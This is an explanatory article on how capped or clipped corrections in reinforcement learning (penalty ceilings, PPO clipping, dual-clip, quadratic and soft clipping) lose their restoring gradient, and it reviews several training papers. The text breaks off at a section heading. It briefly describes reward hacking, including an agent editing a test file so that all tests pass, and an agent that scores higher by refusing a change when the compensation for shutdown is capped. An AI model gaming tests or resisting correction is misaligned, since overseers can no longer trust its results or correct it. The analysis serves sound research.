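# When Safety Corrections Hit Their Limits: Clipped Penalties, Capped Rewards and Bounded Compensation

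## What it means for a correction to saturate

Developers who train AI agents usually add corrections, which are terms in the objective or the learning rule that keep behaviour within what the designers want. Examples include a penalty for overspending a budget, a penalty for drifting from a trusted earlier model, and a reweighting of old training data. Most corrections have a limit, either because an engineer wrote a cap into the code or because the formula cannot exceed a certain value. A correction *saturates* when it reaches its limit and stops growing as behaviour gets worse. The behaviours over which it stays constant make up its *flat region*. In that region, the correction adds nothing to the *restoring gradient*, the part of the learning signal that pushes an agent back towards acceptable behaviour.

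### A penalty with a ceiling

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for each unit of some bad behaviour, and for x units it loses min(2x, 10) points, or 2 points per unit up to a maximum of 10. Until x reaches 5, the penalty is twice the gain, so the net payoff is −x. Beyond that, the penalty stays at 10 while the agent still gains a point per unit, so its net payoff is x − 10, which is positive once x exceeds 10.

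| x | Gain | Penalty | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | +5 |

A learner that starts at x = 0 and moves in small steps stays there, because every small step lowers its payoff, so the penalty appears to work. If the same learner starts at x = 6, it moves further from 0, because moving to 7 improves its payoff from −4 to −3 and each further unit improves it again. It would do better at 0 than at 6, but to get there in small steps it would first have to accept a lower payoff at x = 5.

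A planner compares whole outcomes before it acts, so the dip doesn't stop it. If it can reach x = 15, it goes straight there, whether it starts at 0 or 6, because +5 beats 0. If it can get no further than 8, it goes to 0. The planner's choice therefore depends on whether its options extend past 10, while the small-step learner's path depends on whether anything carries it past 5, such as an oversized update, noisy data or a starting model that already misbehaves.

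An agent can plan to enter the flat region only if it knows, or has worked out, where the penalty stops growing. It can also drift into the region without knowing this. The two cases leave different evidence, because if the agent drifted, training logs should show it moving there gradually.

### Three different failures

The correction in the table fails because the cost stops growing while the gain it opposes keeps growing. Raising the ceiling to 30 moves the turning point to x = 15 and the break-even point to x = 30, which helps only if the agent cannot get that far.

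A penalty can also be large enough and still give the learner no gradient. If we remove the gain from the example, leaving only the penalty min(2x, 10), then x = 0 is clearly best and a planner chooses it. But a learner that starts at x = 8 and takes small steps stays there, because the penalty is 10 at both x = 7 and x = 9.

A reward can also be too small to offset the loss it is meant to cover. If an agent loses 15 points by accepting a change and the designers cap the reward for accepting it at 10, the agent ends up 5 points short. A better learning algorithm would not fix this, because the agent does score higher by refusing. Compensatory rewards, which are meant to leave an agent no worse off when its operators shut it down, can fall short in this way.

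### How training turns scores into behaviour

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a policy might answer a question 70 per cent of the time and decline 30 per cent of the time. Training shifts these probabilities towards actions that raise a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that only approximates the designers' goal. If the goal is working software, the proxy might be the share of tests that pass. Suppose an honest attempt passes 7 tests out of 10, while an agent that edits the test file passes all 10 and fixes nothing. The second agent is *reward hacking*, because it raises the proxy from 0.7 to 1.0 while the value of the work falls to zero.

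Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists cruder symptoms of over-optimizing a proxy, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. Some developers avoid a learned proxy where they can. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

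Most language-model training of this kind uses a *policy gradient*. The learner samples an action, finds the direction in its parameters that would make that action more likely, and moves along it in proportion to the action's score (backwards, if the score is negative). Suppose a harmful action scores −10 and a safe one scores 0, and a single parameter sets the probability p of the safe action through a logistic curve. The expected gradient towards safety is then 10p(1 − p), which is 2.5 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a policy that is safe once in a thousand tries. The gradient is smaller, even though the penalty is the same, because a policy that is nearly always harmful rarely produces a safe action to compare with the harmful one.

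*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that when the rewards for a model's answers to an input have a small standard deviation, the expected gradient for that input is close to zero, however low the average reward is.

A hard clip causes the same loss of learning signal in robot control. A robot arm can accelerate only so fast, and engineers often let the policy output any number and then clip it to the permitted range. Ciosek and Whiteson (2018), in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two outputs beyond the limit then produce the same motion and the same value, so the learner gets no information about whether to raise or lower its output. It gets that information only when it happens to sample an output inside the range. In the gain-free version of the example, a policy centred on x = 8 with a standard deviation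 of 1 samples a value below 5 about once in 740 tries.

Their remedy widens the random variation when the estimated value goes flat, which makes a useful sample more likely. It would help less in the original example, where the gain persists. There the penalty pushes the policy's centre back with a force of 2 times the share of samples below 5, against a constant force of 1 from the gain. The penalty is stronger only if more than half the samples fall below 5.

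Learners usually use the *advantage*, which is how much better an action scored than the average for that situation, rather than the raw score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

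If all four answers break a rule that carries a fixed penalty of 10, the rewards become −9, −9, −10 and −10, but the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. The penalty lowers every reward in the group equally, so it cancels out and the model learns nothing from it. If only one of the correct answers had broken the rule, its advantage would have dropped to about −1.7.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. *DAPO* therefore discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and samples others until the batch is full. Adding this step raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. Discarding tied groups is a good way to save computation, but it does not correct a fault that all the answers in a group share.

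Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the overall size of the differences between scores doesn't affect the advantages. Four answers that score −10, −10, −10 and −9.99 receive the same advantages as four that score −10, −10, −10 and 0. So if nothing else separates the answers, a penalty that flattens out gradually keeps its full effect on training under GRPO, while a hard cap removes that effect once the scores tie. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, the effect of a gradually flattening penalty fades.

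### A capped penalty in a real training run

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) used penalties very close to min(2x, 10). They trained language-model agents with Dr. GRPO to finish tasks within a stated budget of steps, tokens or calls to other software. Completing a task earned a reward of 1. One of the penalties was zero within the budget, grew in proportion to the overrun, and stopped growing at 0.5 once the agent had used twice its budget. On a budget of 10 steps, a success in 15 steps nets 0.75, while a success in 20 or 40 steps nets 0.5. Giving up within the budget nets 0, so an agent that needs 40 steps to solve the task still earns more by solving it than by giving up.

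Whether an agent can reach the flat region depends on limits set outside the formula, such as the maximum number of turns. The larger of the two models had at most 40 turns per task, and its training budgets ran from 10 to 29 steps. The penalty saturates at double the budget, so only the budgets of 10, 15 and 18 steps left room to reach saturation. *DAPO* introduced the penalty for long answers, and its version reaches the floor of −1 at 20,480 tokens. Generation stops at the same length, so no answer could enter the flat region.

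Lamb and colleagues also work out when the restoring gradient disappears. If every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, a fixed penalty cancels out, whatever its size. The graded penalty still ranks those attempts until it saturates for all of them. If the attempts also share the same task outcome, the group then gives no signal. Lamb and colleagues expect groups in which every attempt exceeds the budget and none succeeds to occur early in training at tight budgets. A fixed penalty alone would give no signal in those groups.

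Another of their methods learns a penalty for overspending, raising it whenever the agent overspends more often than a target rate. They cap the penalty at 1 and acknowledge that an agent may keep exceeding the target rate once the penalty reaches the cap. This happens when the capped penalty is too small to outweigh the incentive to overspend.

The capped linear penalty did worst of the ten budget-aware methods. Its success within budget averaged 14.0 percentage points below the best method at each budget, compared with 2.9 points for the strongest method overall. The results do not show agents running far over budget once the penalty stops growing. The cap alone may not explain the poor performance, because the penalty also starts very small. With a budget of 10, going one step over adds a penalty of 0.05.

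Two penalties that stay constant once the agent exceeds its budget produced comparatively small overruns. One gives any over-budget attempt a score of 0 and the other gives it −1, whether or not it solved the task. Both remove the reward for success, so an agent that is already over budget has nothing more to gain, whereas the runaway in the toy example occurs only if the agent keeps gaining past the ceiling. Most of these comparisons use a single training run per method, so small differences between the methods mean little.

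### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Several corrections limit how far a policy moves, as measured by the *importance ratio*. This is an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. Suppose an old policy chose action A 20 times in 100 and action B 80 times, and the current policy would choose A 30 per cent of the time. The ratio is 1.5 for A and 0.875 for B. Weighting the old samples by these ratios turns the counts of 20 and 80 into 30 and 70, as if the current policy had collected them. *Clipping* replaces any ratio beyond a fixed limit with that limit. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that GRPO is based on, includes this kind of clipping in its objective.

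The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares whole policies. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of each action's current probability divided by its probability under the comparison policy, then averaging these logarithms using the current probabilities as weights. If a trusted *reference policy* splits evenly between two actions and the trained policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. A *KL penalty* penalizes the learner in proportion to this divergence. Lambert explains that this direction of comparison gives a large penalty for favouring outputs that are unlikely under the reference policy.

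Training code normally estimates the divergence from text the model generates. A single sample can be negative (the rarer action above contributes −1.61), although the true average never is.

A KL penalty can have a ceiling even if no engineer caps it. In this example, the divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when the trained policy drops one action altogether. Committing fully to an action that the reference policy takes 1 per cent of the time gives a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6. The ceiling depends on how unlikely the behaviour is under the reference policy.

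### Saturation in control engineering

The term comes from control engineering, where an actuator saturates when it reaches the end of its range. *Integrator Anti-windup*, a University of Illinois course lecture, gives the examples of a motor that accepts 0 to 3 volts and a car whose steering turns 30 degrees either way. Such limits are most dangerous in a system that diverges on its own. Take dx/dt = x + u, where x is the distance from the desired state and the control u must lie between −1 and 1. At x = 0.9, full opposing control returns the system to the desired state. At x = 1.1, the same control leaves x growing at 0.1 per unit of time, and then faster, and no control strategy can bring it back. In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) warned that, in general, bounded control can stabilise an unstable system only locally. The published version, Stein (2003),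 adds that the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 and again in 1993 after unstable oscillations in which its actuators saturated. One precaution is to limit operators' commands with a filter, like the one Kapasouris, Athans and Stein (1988) built in *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Unstable Plants with Saturating Actuators*. The analogy with training is imperfect, and the difference makes a capped penalty look worse, because a saturated actuator still pushes as hard as it can, while a learner responds to the slope of a penalty, which is zero once the penalty saturates.

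### Why designers use bounds

Unbounded corrections can also make training unstable. Importance ratios multiply along a text, so if each of 100 tokens becomes 10 per cent more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is nearly 13,800. An average that includes a few weights this large has enormous variance, so it swings widely from one batch of data to the next. Lambert gives the standard reason for clipping in PPO, which is that ratios far from 1 can cause destructively large updates, and a policy badly damaged by one step may not recover.

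Bounds also protect against faulty scores. Suppose a grader malfunctions and scores four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1,000, when only the first is correct. Under GRPO, the correct answer gets an advantage of −0.58, the same to two decimal places as the two wrong answers that scored 0, while the wrong answer that scored 1,000 gets +1.73. Capping scores at 1 puts the correct answer clearly above the two that scored 0 and reduces the damage from the error. But if the 1,000 were genuine, the cap would erase the difference between that answer and the one that scored 1.

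Penalties can themselves add noise. *DAPO* reports that penalizing every answer that was cut off at the length limit punished sound reasoning just for being long. Leaving those answers out of the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 per cent.

A cap can also set a priority between outcomes. Lamb and colleagues capped their learned price so that a success over budget would never score below a failure within budget. A penalty that gives every over-budget attempt −1 ranks that success below the failure. This penalty generally produced the best compliance with budgets, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 points below the best method, compared with 3.3 points below for the version that gives over-budget attempts 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. No method complied perfectly, and they still recommend an external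 cutoff for budgets that must not be exceeded.

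## PPO's clipped probability ratio in language-model training

PPO and GRPO are the dominant algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models. They need a clip because generating answers is slow, so training code often takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers, and the scores become less reliable for guiding updates with every further step.

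Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited the damage by changing what training maximises. For each sampled action, the PPO objective is

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where r is the importance ratio, A is the advantage and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. With that setting, the clip's limits are 0.8 and 1.2. In a language model, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

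The clipped objective averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and training with neither averaged −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task.

### Where the gradient vanishes

The last column of this table gives the slope of the objective as r rises. Training makes the action more likely if the slope is positive and less likely if it is negative.

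| Advantage | Ratio r | r × A | Clipped ratio × A | Objective | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1 |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1 |

The slope is zero in two rows, one where a good action has already become 50 per cent more likely and one where a bad action has already become half as likely. In both, the policy has moved in the direction indicated by the score and passed the bound. If it has moved in the opposite direction, the slope keeps its full strength however far the ratio has gone.

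That asymmetry comes from taking the minimum. Without it, a good action whose ratio had fallen to r = 0.5 would be clipped to 0.8, where the gradient is zero, so the update would not raise its probability again. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) trained PPO without the minimum, and it failed on every task.

PPO caps the gain, whereas in the min(2x, 10) example the penalty stopped growing while the gain continued. A good action adds no more to PPO's objective at r = 1.5 than at r = 1.2, so that sample stops pushing the policy further from the old one, but it doesn't pull the policy back.

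### How ratios pass the bound anyway

The remaining push comes from other samples, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. Suppose one parameter controls how often a model writes "therefore", shifting the word's log-odds equally in essays and proofs. The word's probability starts at 10 per cent in essays and 50 per cent in proofs, and its advantage is positive in both. As training raises the parameter, the essay ratio reaches 1.2 when the proof ratio is only 1.10. The proof samples keep raising the parameter until their own ratio reaches 1.2, by which point the essay ratio is 1.43.

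Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that also moves a clipped ratio outward, a small enough step takes that ratio further outside the clipping range. In a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held 25 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum add to the problem because they keep moving in the direction of earlier gradients.

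Researchers have known for years that PPO's probability ratios can move outside the clipping interval. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites Ilyas and colleagues (2018) and Engstrom and colleagues (2020) for this finding. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every robot task, and on three tasks over 30 per cent of ratios lay outside the interval. The clip still restrains the policy. When Wang and colleagues widened ε to 0.6 or removed the clip, ratios grew much larger and training failed on all the tasks.

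They also tried a repair called rollback, which reverses the objective's slope beyond the bound and leaves the objective unchanged inside the interval. This is close to a direct test of whether the lack of a restoring gradient matters. On a simulated humanoid, average reward rose by 11 per cent. On the other robot tasks, results ranged from an 18 per cent gain on one walking task to a slight loss on a reaching task, but they are harder to attribute to rollback because the interval was also widened from 0.2 to 0.3. On Atari games the improvement was not significant. A restoring gradient therefore seems to help somewhat on some tasks.

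The clip's more important limitation for safety is that it restricts how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total from the trusted reference policy. Each new batch comes from the current policy, so every ratio returns to 1 and the policy may move another 20 per cent. Ten increases of 20 per cent multiply an action's probability by 6.2. Developers who want to limit the total distance add a KL penalty.

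### Dual-clip PPO

PPO's objective keeps its full slope when a bad action has become more likely. In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed that slope in extreme cases. They were training an agent at Tencent to play one-against-one matches of *Honor of Kings*, an online battle game. Their system gathered play from many machines running different versions of the policy, so some of the data was well out of date. If an old version took an action 1 per cent of the time and the current version takes it half the time, the probability ratio is 50. With an advantage of −1, the sample's gradient with respect to the action's log-probability is 50 times that of a fresh sample, and a few such samples can dominate a batch. Off-policy methods outside PPO truncate importance weights for the same reason.

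When an action's advantage A is negative, dual-clip PPO keeps the objective from falling below c × A. Ye and colleagues set c to 3, so with an advantage of −1, the objective cannot fall below −3, and its slope is zero once the probability ratio passes 3.

Suppose updates on other data have raised the probability of a bad action from 2 to 8 per cent, giving a ratio of 4. With standard PPO, a sample of that action would lower its probability. With dual-clip PPO and a limit of 3, the sample has no effect because its ratio is above the limit. This is the same fault as in min(2x, 10), which stops increasing once x reaches 5.

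The flat region lasts only while training uses the old data, though. When the current policy generates new samples, the ratio returns to 1 and the bad action, which now appears four times as often, gets its full negative gradient. The flat region therefore probably delays the correction, and the delay could be long in a system whose data always lags behind the current policy.

The agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, so the extra clip is at least compatible with strong play. Ye and colleagues measured the contribution of several other components by removing them, but they didn't test the extra clip this way, so we can't tell from their results how much it helped or hurt.

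### A quadratic penalty in place of the clip

Xie and colleagues replace the clip with a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation:

r × A − (|A| / 2ε) × (r − 1)²

For a good action with A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of the objective is 1 at r = 1, 0.5 at r = 1.1, zero at r = 1.2 and −1.5 at r = 1.5. The objective therefore peaks where PPO's clip begins, and past that point its gradient pushes the ratio back down. *Simple Policy Optimization* covered games and simulated robots, and *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) has since applied the penalty to controllers that plan by sampling possible actions.

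The penalty is multiplied by the size of the advantage, which is zero when every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward. In such a tied group, the restoring gradient disappears along with the rest of the learning signal. If a model solves a problem 70 per cent of the time and is sampled three times, the group will be tied in 37 per cent of cases.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ratio is a poor measure of how much a language model has changed. If a rare, well-scored token rises in probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100, although almost no probability has moved. With ε = 0.2, the quadratic penalty multiplies that token's ordinary gradient by −494. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, inside PPO's interval, although 19 percentage points have moved.

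Their alternative, DRPO, penalises the absolute change in a token's probability, so the restoring pull stays bounded. They report more stable and efficient training across several model sizes. With DRPO's limit set at 0.2, the rare token keeps more than 99 per cent of its ordinary gradient, and the pull reverses only when its probability has risen by 20 percentage points. This helps a model explore, but a rare, unwanted phrase can also become a hundred times more common with almost no resistance if the reward wrongly favours it.

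### Clipping-Free Policy Optimization on reasoning tasks

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, brought the quadratic penalty into language-model training as CFPO, which replaces the clip by changing one line of code. They argue that clipping causes unstable training and reward hacking.

They trained 80 models on mathematical reasoning. For 48 of these, they started from base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters and trained on each batch 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. For the other 32, all with 3 billion parameters, they also varied how many smaller batches they split each batch into. The main runs had no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a test of competition-style mathematics.

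| Starting model | GRPO, 4 uses | GRPO, 8 | GRPO, 16 | CFPO, 4 uses | CFPO, 8 | CFPO, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 55.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 57.4 | 53.0 | 38.0 |
| 3B base | 64.8 | 46.2 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| 7B base | 72.2 | 71.0 | 0.2 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 20.6 |
| 1.5B instruct | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| 3B instruct | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
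| 7B instruct | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

GRPO deteriorates at 8 uses in the four smaller models and collapses in nearly all of them by 16. CFPO holds up much better, but at 16 uses the 7B base model still falls to 20.6 per cent, and the 1.5B base model solves only 2 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

At 4 uses, GRPO and CFPO show no consistent difference on MATH500, but on GSM8K the 1.5B base model scored 72.9 per cent with GRPO and 57.0 with CFPO, and the 7B base model scored 76.2 and 66.1. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaker instruction-following, since the CFPO models more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

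GRPO may collapse because clipped samples have no restoring gradient. The share of clipped samples rises sharply just before the collapse, which fits this explanation, but a run failing for some other reason would probably also push many ratios past the bound. In the 3B runs, the KL divergence between successive policies was about the same for GRPO and CFPO. GRPO should have taken larger steps if clipping were letting its policy move too far, so this result counts against that explanation. It also counts against the idea that CFPO is stable only because it moves less. However, an average can hide a few extreme tokens, so the measurement doesn't rule out either explanation.

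### The claim that clipping causes reward hacking

The evidence about reward hacking comes from a separate set of runs, in which Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama3-8B against a learned model of human preferences. The baseline was RLOO, which scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt and here uses PPO's clip. They ran both methods with and without a KL penalty.

In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, another language model judges the answers. Such judges tend to favour long answers, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for that. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The last column averages six tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

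| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| RLOO | 21.8 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| RLOO, no KL penalty | 22.1 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| CFPO | 20.1 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| CFPO, no KL penalty | 22.5 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

CFPO is a one-line change that brings useful improvements over RLOO. It beats RLOO on length-controlled AlpacaEval by 4.0 points with the KL penalty and by 3.4 without it. RLOO's answers grew longer as its reward rose, while CFPO's stayed about the same length. CFPO also loses less of the starting model's general ability, 4 to 5 per cent compared with 12 to 16 per cent for RLOO.

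These results don't show that the clip causes reward hacking. Longer answers score higher because of the preference model, and CFPO and RLOO both train against the same one. CFPO also exploits length, but less than RLOO does. CFPO's raw AlpacaEval score rose by 13.6 points over the starting model and its length-controlled score by 6.0, so more than half of the gain disappears after controlling for length. RLOO's scores rose by 14.7 and 2.0 points, respectively.

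The comparison changed only the objective, but the two objectives differ in more than the pull beyond the bound. Inside the interval, CFPO weakens each update as the ratio moves away from 1, so at r = 1.1 a good action gets half the push it gets from PPO. CFPO also pulls harder on samples that have moved the wrong way. For a bad action at r = 1.5, its slope is −3.5, compared with −1 for PPO. Any of these differences could have produced the results.

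A slower optimiser would explain the Llama results about as well. RLOO's reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while CFPO's rose steadily. A policy that has moved less towards a flawed reward will usually have exploited it less and kept more of its earlier abilities. Çağatan and colleagues credit "conservative updates" for the preserved abilities. CFPO matched RLOO on Arena-Hard, so it wasn't simply undertrained, but a clipped run stopped at the right moment might have done as well.

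One could separate the explanations by lowering RLOO's learning rate or narrowing its interval, then comparing the two methods at equal reward. Çağatan and colleagues used the training library's default settings throughout and ran no such comparison. Adding rollback to the baseline would be a better test, because it adds the missing pull back toward the interval without changing anything inside it.

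The runs without a KL penalty are weaker evidence than they seem. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, so removing it was a small change. Even so, removing it increased RLOO's loss of general ability from 12 to 16 per cent, while CFPO's loss barely changed. CFPO's own penalty cannot hold the model near its starting point, because it measures distance from the previous policy and restarts with every batch. Slower drift in CFPO would explain the difference.

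### Soft clipping

Proponents of soft clipping make the opposite complaint, that hard clipping wastes information because the tokens whose gradients it removes are often rare ones that the model is just learning to use. *DAPO* addressed this by widening the upper side of the interval. Soft clipping goes further and keeps a gradient for every token outside the interval, in the direction set by the score. That direction is outward, so soft clipping supplies no gradient to bring the ratio back toward the interval.

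GPPO gives each clipped token a constant weight on the gradient of its log-probability. *From log π to π* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is risky because the same weight pushes harder on the probability itself as the token gets rarer. For a token with a negative advantage, the slope with respect to its probability is 1.6 times that of a fresh sample when the token is at half its old probability, and 8 times when it is at a tenth. The paper's own method, DGPO, also pushes the ratio further outside the clipping interval, but the push weakens as the ratio moves away. The table compares slopes for advantages of +1 and −1, with ε = 0.2 and DGPO at its recommended settings.

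| Sample | Hard clip | Quadratic penalty | GPPO | DGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action, r = 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Bad action, r = 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

Fu and colleagues trained reasoning models by splitting each large batch into smaller ones and making 16 updates per large batch. GPPO and two related soft-clipping methods, CISPO and CE-GPPO, collapsed during training. GRPO, which uses a hard clip, did not collapse but levelled off below DGPO. With 1.5 billion parameters, DGPO averaged 52.7 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 48.4. With 7 billion, DGPO averaged 62.0 per cent and GRPO 58.9.

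*It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2025) gives a simpler version, which replaces r with (1 − α)r + α, where α is usually between 0.1 and 0.4. The slope is then (1 − α)A everywhere, compared with A for the objective without a clip. Unless the loss has other terms, the method amounts to removing the clip and taking steps 10 to 40 per cent smaller.

DGPO's results count against the view that GRPO fails mainly because it lacks a restoring gradient. DGPO fills the flat region with a gradient of the opposite sign and still does better than the hard clip. However, the two sets of experiments strained training differently. Çağatan and colleagues found that splitting a fresh batch into small pieces is much less destabilising than reusing the whole batch, and they saw their largest gains under heavy reuse. Fu and colleagues relied on splitting, where GRPO was never close to collapse and had more to gain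 from extra signal. An outward gradient may help while the data is fresh and a restoring one once it is stale, but neither team tested the other's method.

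## Why random rewards improved some models, and whether clipping explains it

In ordinary training the reward and the clip act together, so it is hard to tell what the clip does by itself. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the information from the reward by giving each answer a 1 or a 0 at random. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

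| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a wrong answer the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The gain from random rewards doesn't come from favouring correct answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if 12 of 16 answers are correct, about six of those 12 get a positive advantage and about six a negative one. Changing the chance of a reward to 70, 30 or even 0.1 per cent gave similar gains at different speeds. A reward that was always 0 changed nothing, because all the answers in a group got the same reward. Co-author Lambert's Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*,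 gave smaller early figures of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The gains also depended on the test. On the AIME 2024 competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' release, the four substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

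### The gradient that random rewards leave

Shao and colleagues suspected the clip. To see why, suppose an answer's advantage is +A or −A with equal chance, whatever the answer contains. Write r for a token's importance ratio and c for the same ratio after clipping. The average of PPO's objective over the two cases is

½ min(rA, cA) + ½ min(−rA, −cA) = −(A/2) × |r − c|

Inside the interval, c equals r and the average is zero. At r = 1.5 with A = 1, a lucky answer contributes 1.2 and an unlucky one contributes −1.5, so the average is −0.15. The slopes for A = 1 are as follows.

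| Ratio | Slope, lucky answer | Slope, unlucky answer | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Clipping can only remove a single sample's gradient, but with random rewards it leaves an average gradient that pulls the probability ratio back toward the clipping interval. When the ratio is outside the interval, clipping removes the gradient from the half of the answers that would push it further out. The other half still push it back in, because PPO's objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms.

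The derivation assumes that a token's ratio does not depend on the random reward its answer received, which is nearly true in this experiment. Training split each batch of 1,024 answers into eight updates of 128, so an answer's reward could not have changed its tokens' ratios before the update that used it. If training reused the same answers many times, rewarded answers would already have become more likely, and more of the ratios above 1.2 would belong to samples with no gradient.

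The upper limit holds back rare tokens but not the most common ones. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to pass the limit, which is impossible, so the downward pull never applies to it or to any other token above 0.83. A token with probability 0.01 meets the downward pull at 0.012. Over many batches, this difference could concentrate the model on what it already tends to do.

### The upper and lower limits affect entropy in opposite ways

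That argument leaves out the lower limit. The rare token also gets an upward pull if it falls below 0.008, which protects it from disappearing. The upper limit therefore reduces *entropy*, the spread of the policy's choices, and the lower limit raises it. (For two options, entropy is 0.69 at an even split and 0.33 at 90 to 10.)

The two effects don't quite cancel. Raising the rare token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 takes a log-odds shift of 0.18, while lowering it to 0.008 takes a shift of 0.23, so random drift reaches the upper limit sooner. The pull on the log-odds is also about 1.5 times as strong at the upper limit as at the lower one. Standard clipping should therefore make rare tokens rarer even when the rewards are random.

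Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and found that its entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so lower entropy can't be the general cause of the gains. Concentrating a policy on its most likely answers also helps only if those answers are good. When they trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

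*DAPO* addresses the same asymmetry in training with real rewards, where it is a more serious problem because a rare but helpful token repeatedly gets a positive advantage and keeps hitting the upper limit. *DAPO* raises that limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets a token with a probability of 0.01 reach 0.0128 in one batch. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push some tokens' probabilities towards zero. The change raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38 per cent. It also lets the probability of rare behaviour rise faster when a faulty reward happens to favour it. Ten increases of 28 per cent multiply a probability by 11.8, compared with 6.2 for ten increases of 20 per cent.

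### Why concentrating would help Qwen

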